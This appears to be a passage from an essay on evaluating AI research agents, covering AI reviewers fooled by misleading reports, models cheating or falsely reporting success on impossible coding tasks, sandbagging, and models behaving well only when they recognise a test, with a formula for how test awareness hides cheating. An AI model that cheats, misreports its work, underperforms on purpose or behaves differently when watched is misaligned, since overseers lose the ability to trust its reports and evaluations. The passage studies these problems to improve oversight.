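AI reviewers did not reliably catch cheating. Greenblatt had separate copies of the model review the work, and misleading reports sometimes convinced them that the task was done, occasionally even when he had told them which kind of cheating to look for. Runs that cheated tended to achieve less but look better, so choosing work by its reviews could mean choosing the worst of it.

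This is one researcher's experience with models that are now out of date, on tasks he deliberately chose to be near the limit of their abilities. He gave a 70% chance that these particular problems would shrink greatly within a year, but thought it very likely that similar ones would persist on tasks where experts disagree and checking is almost as hard as doing the work.

Newer models have done better in a setting designed to discourage cheating. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI auditor look for scores obtained by forbidden means, and they checked its findings by hand. The auditor flagged no final submission from Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra. Jaffe and Sherburn credit this partly to their care with the prompts and tasks. Models have behaved much worse on tasks they couldn't complete honestly. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible coding tasks in which Claude Opus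 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time.

These results come from different models and tasks, so they can't be compared directly. But a clean record on well-designed tasks is weak evidence of what a model will do when it can't succeed honestly, which may happen often in research. Testers can also count only the cheating they recognise. An agent that quietly chose the more flattering of two defensible analyses would probably not appear in these figures.

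### When a model knows that it is being tested

A model's awareness that it is being tested weakens evidence about how it will behave more than evidence about what it can do. A model can pass an honesty test by behaving well whenever it thinks someone is checking, but it can't pass a difficult physics exam merely by realising that it is being tested. The main exception for ability is a model that deliberately does badly to hide what it can do.

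Suppose that a model never cheats when it recognises a test, and that it recognises a share r of them. Then

measured cheating rate = (1 − r) × cheating rate when unaware

If the measured rate is 1% and the model recognises nine tests in ten and never cheats on those, it cheats 10% of the time when it thinks the work is real. If it recognises every test, the measured rate will be zero however often it cheats elsewhere. Running more tests of the same kind makes the measured rate more precise but doesn't correct this error. The measured rate can also be too high, because a model that takes a test for a harmless puzzle may cheat more freely than it would at work.

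All of this can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone. Greenblatt and Stastny distinguish a model that fakes good behaviour from one that acts differently because the situation is obviously a test. They treat both as problems that developers must solve before relying on tests of behaviour, and for most of their essay they assume both are solved. Their case for deferring depends heavily on that assumption.

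Training can make the problem worse. If a developer rewards a model for doing well on an audit, the model might become more honest or just better at recognising audits, and its score would rise either way. In their experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any training method that made the model more alert to being tested. This precaution is sensible, but it works only if the alertness shows in something the researchers measure.

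Developers can also make tests look more like real work or, better still, check samples of real work after the model has done it. This is practical when a single mistake does limited harm. It is much harder for the decisions Greenblatt and Stastny have in mind, such as whether to build a more powerful successor. A developer can't let a model make that decision a hundred times and count the bad outcomes, so it would have to use a simulation. A model capable enough to be trusted with the real decision might well be able to recognize the simulation.
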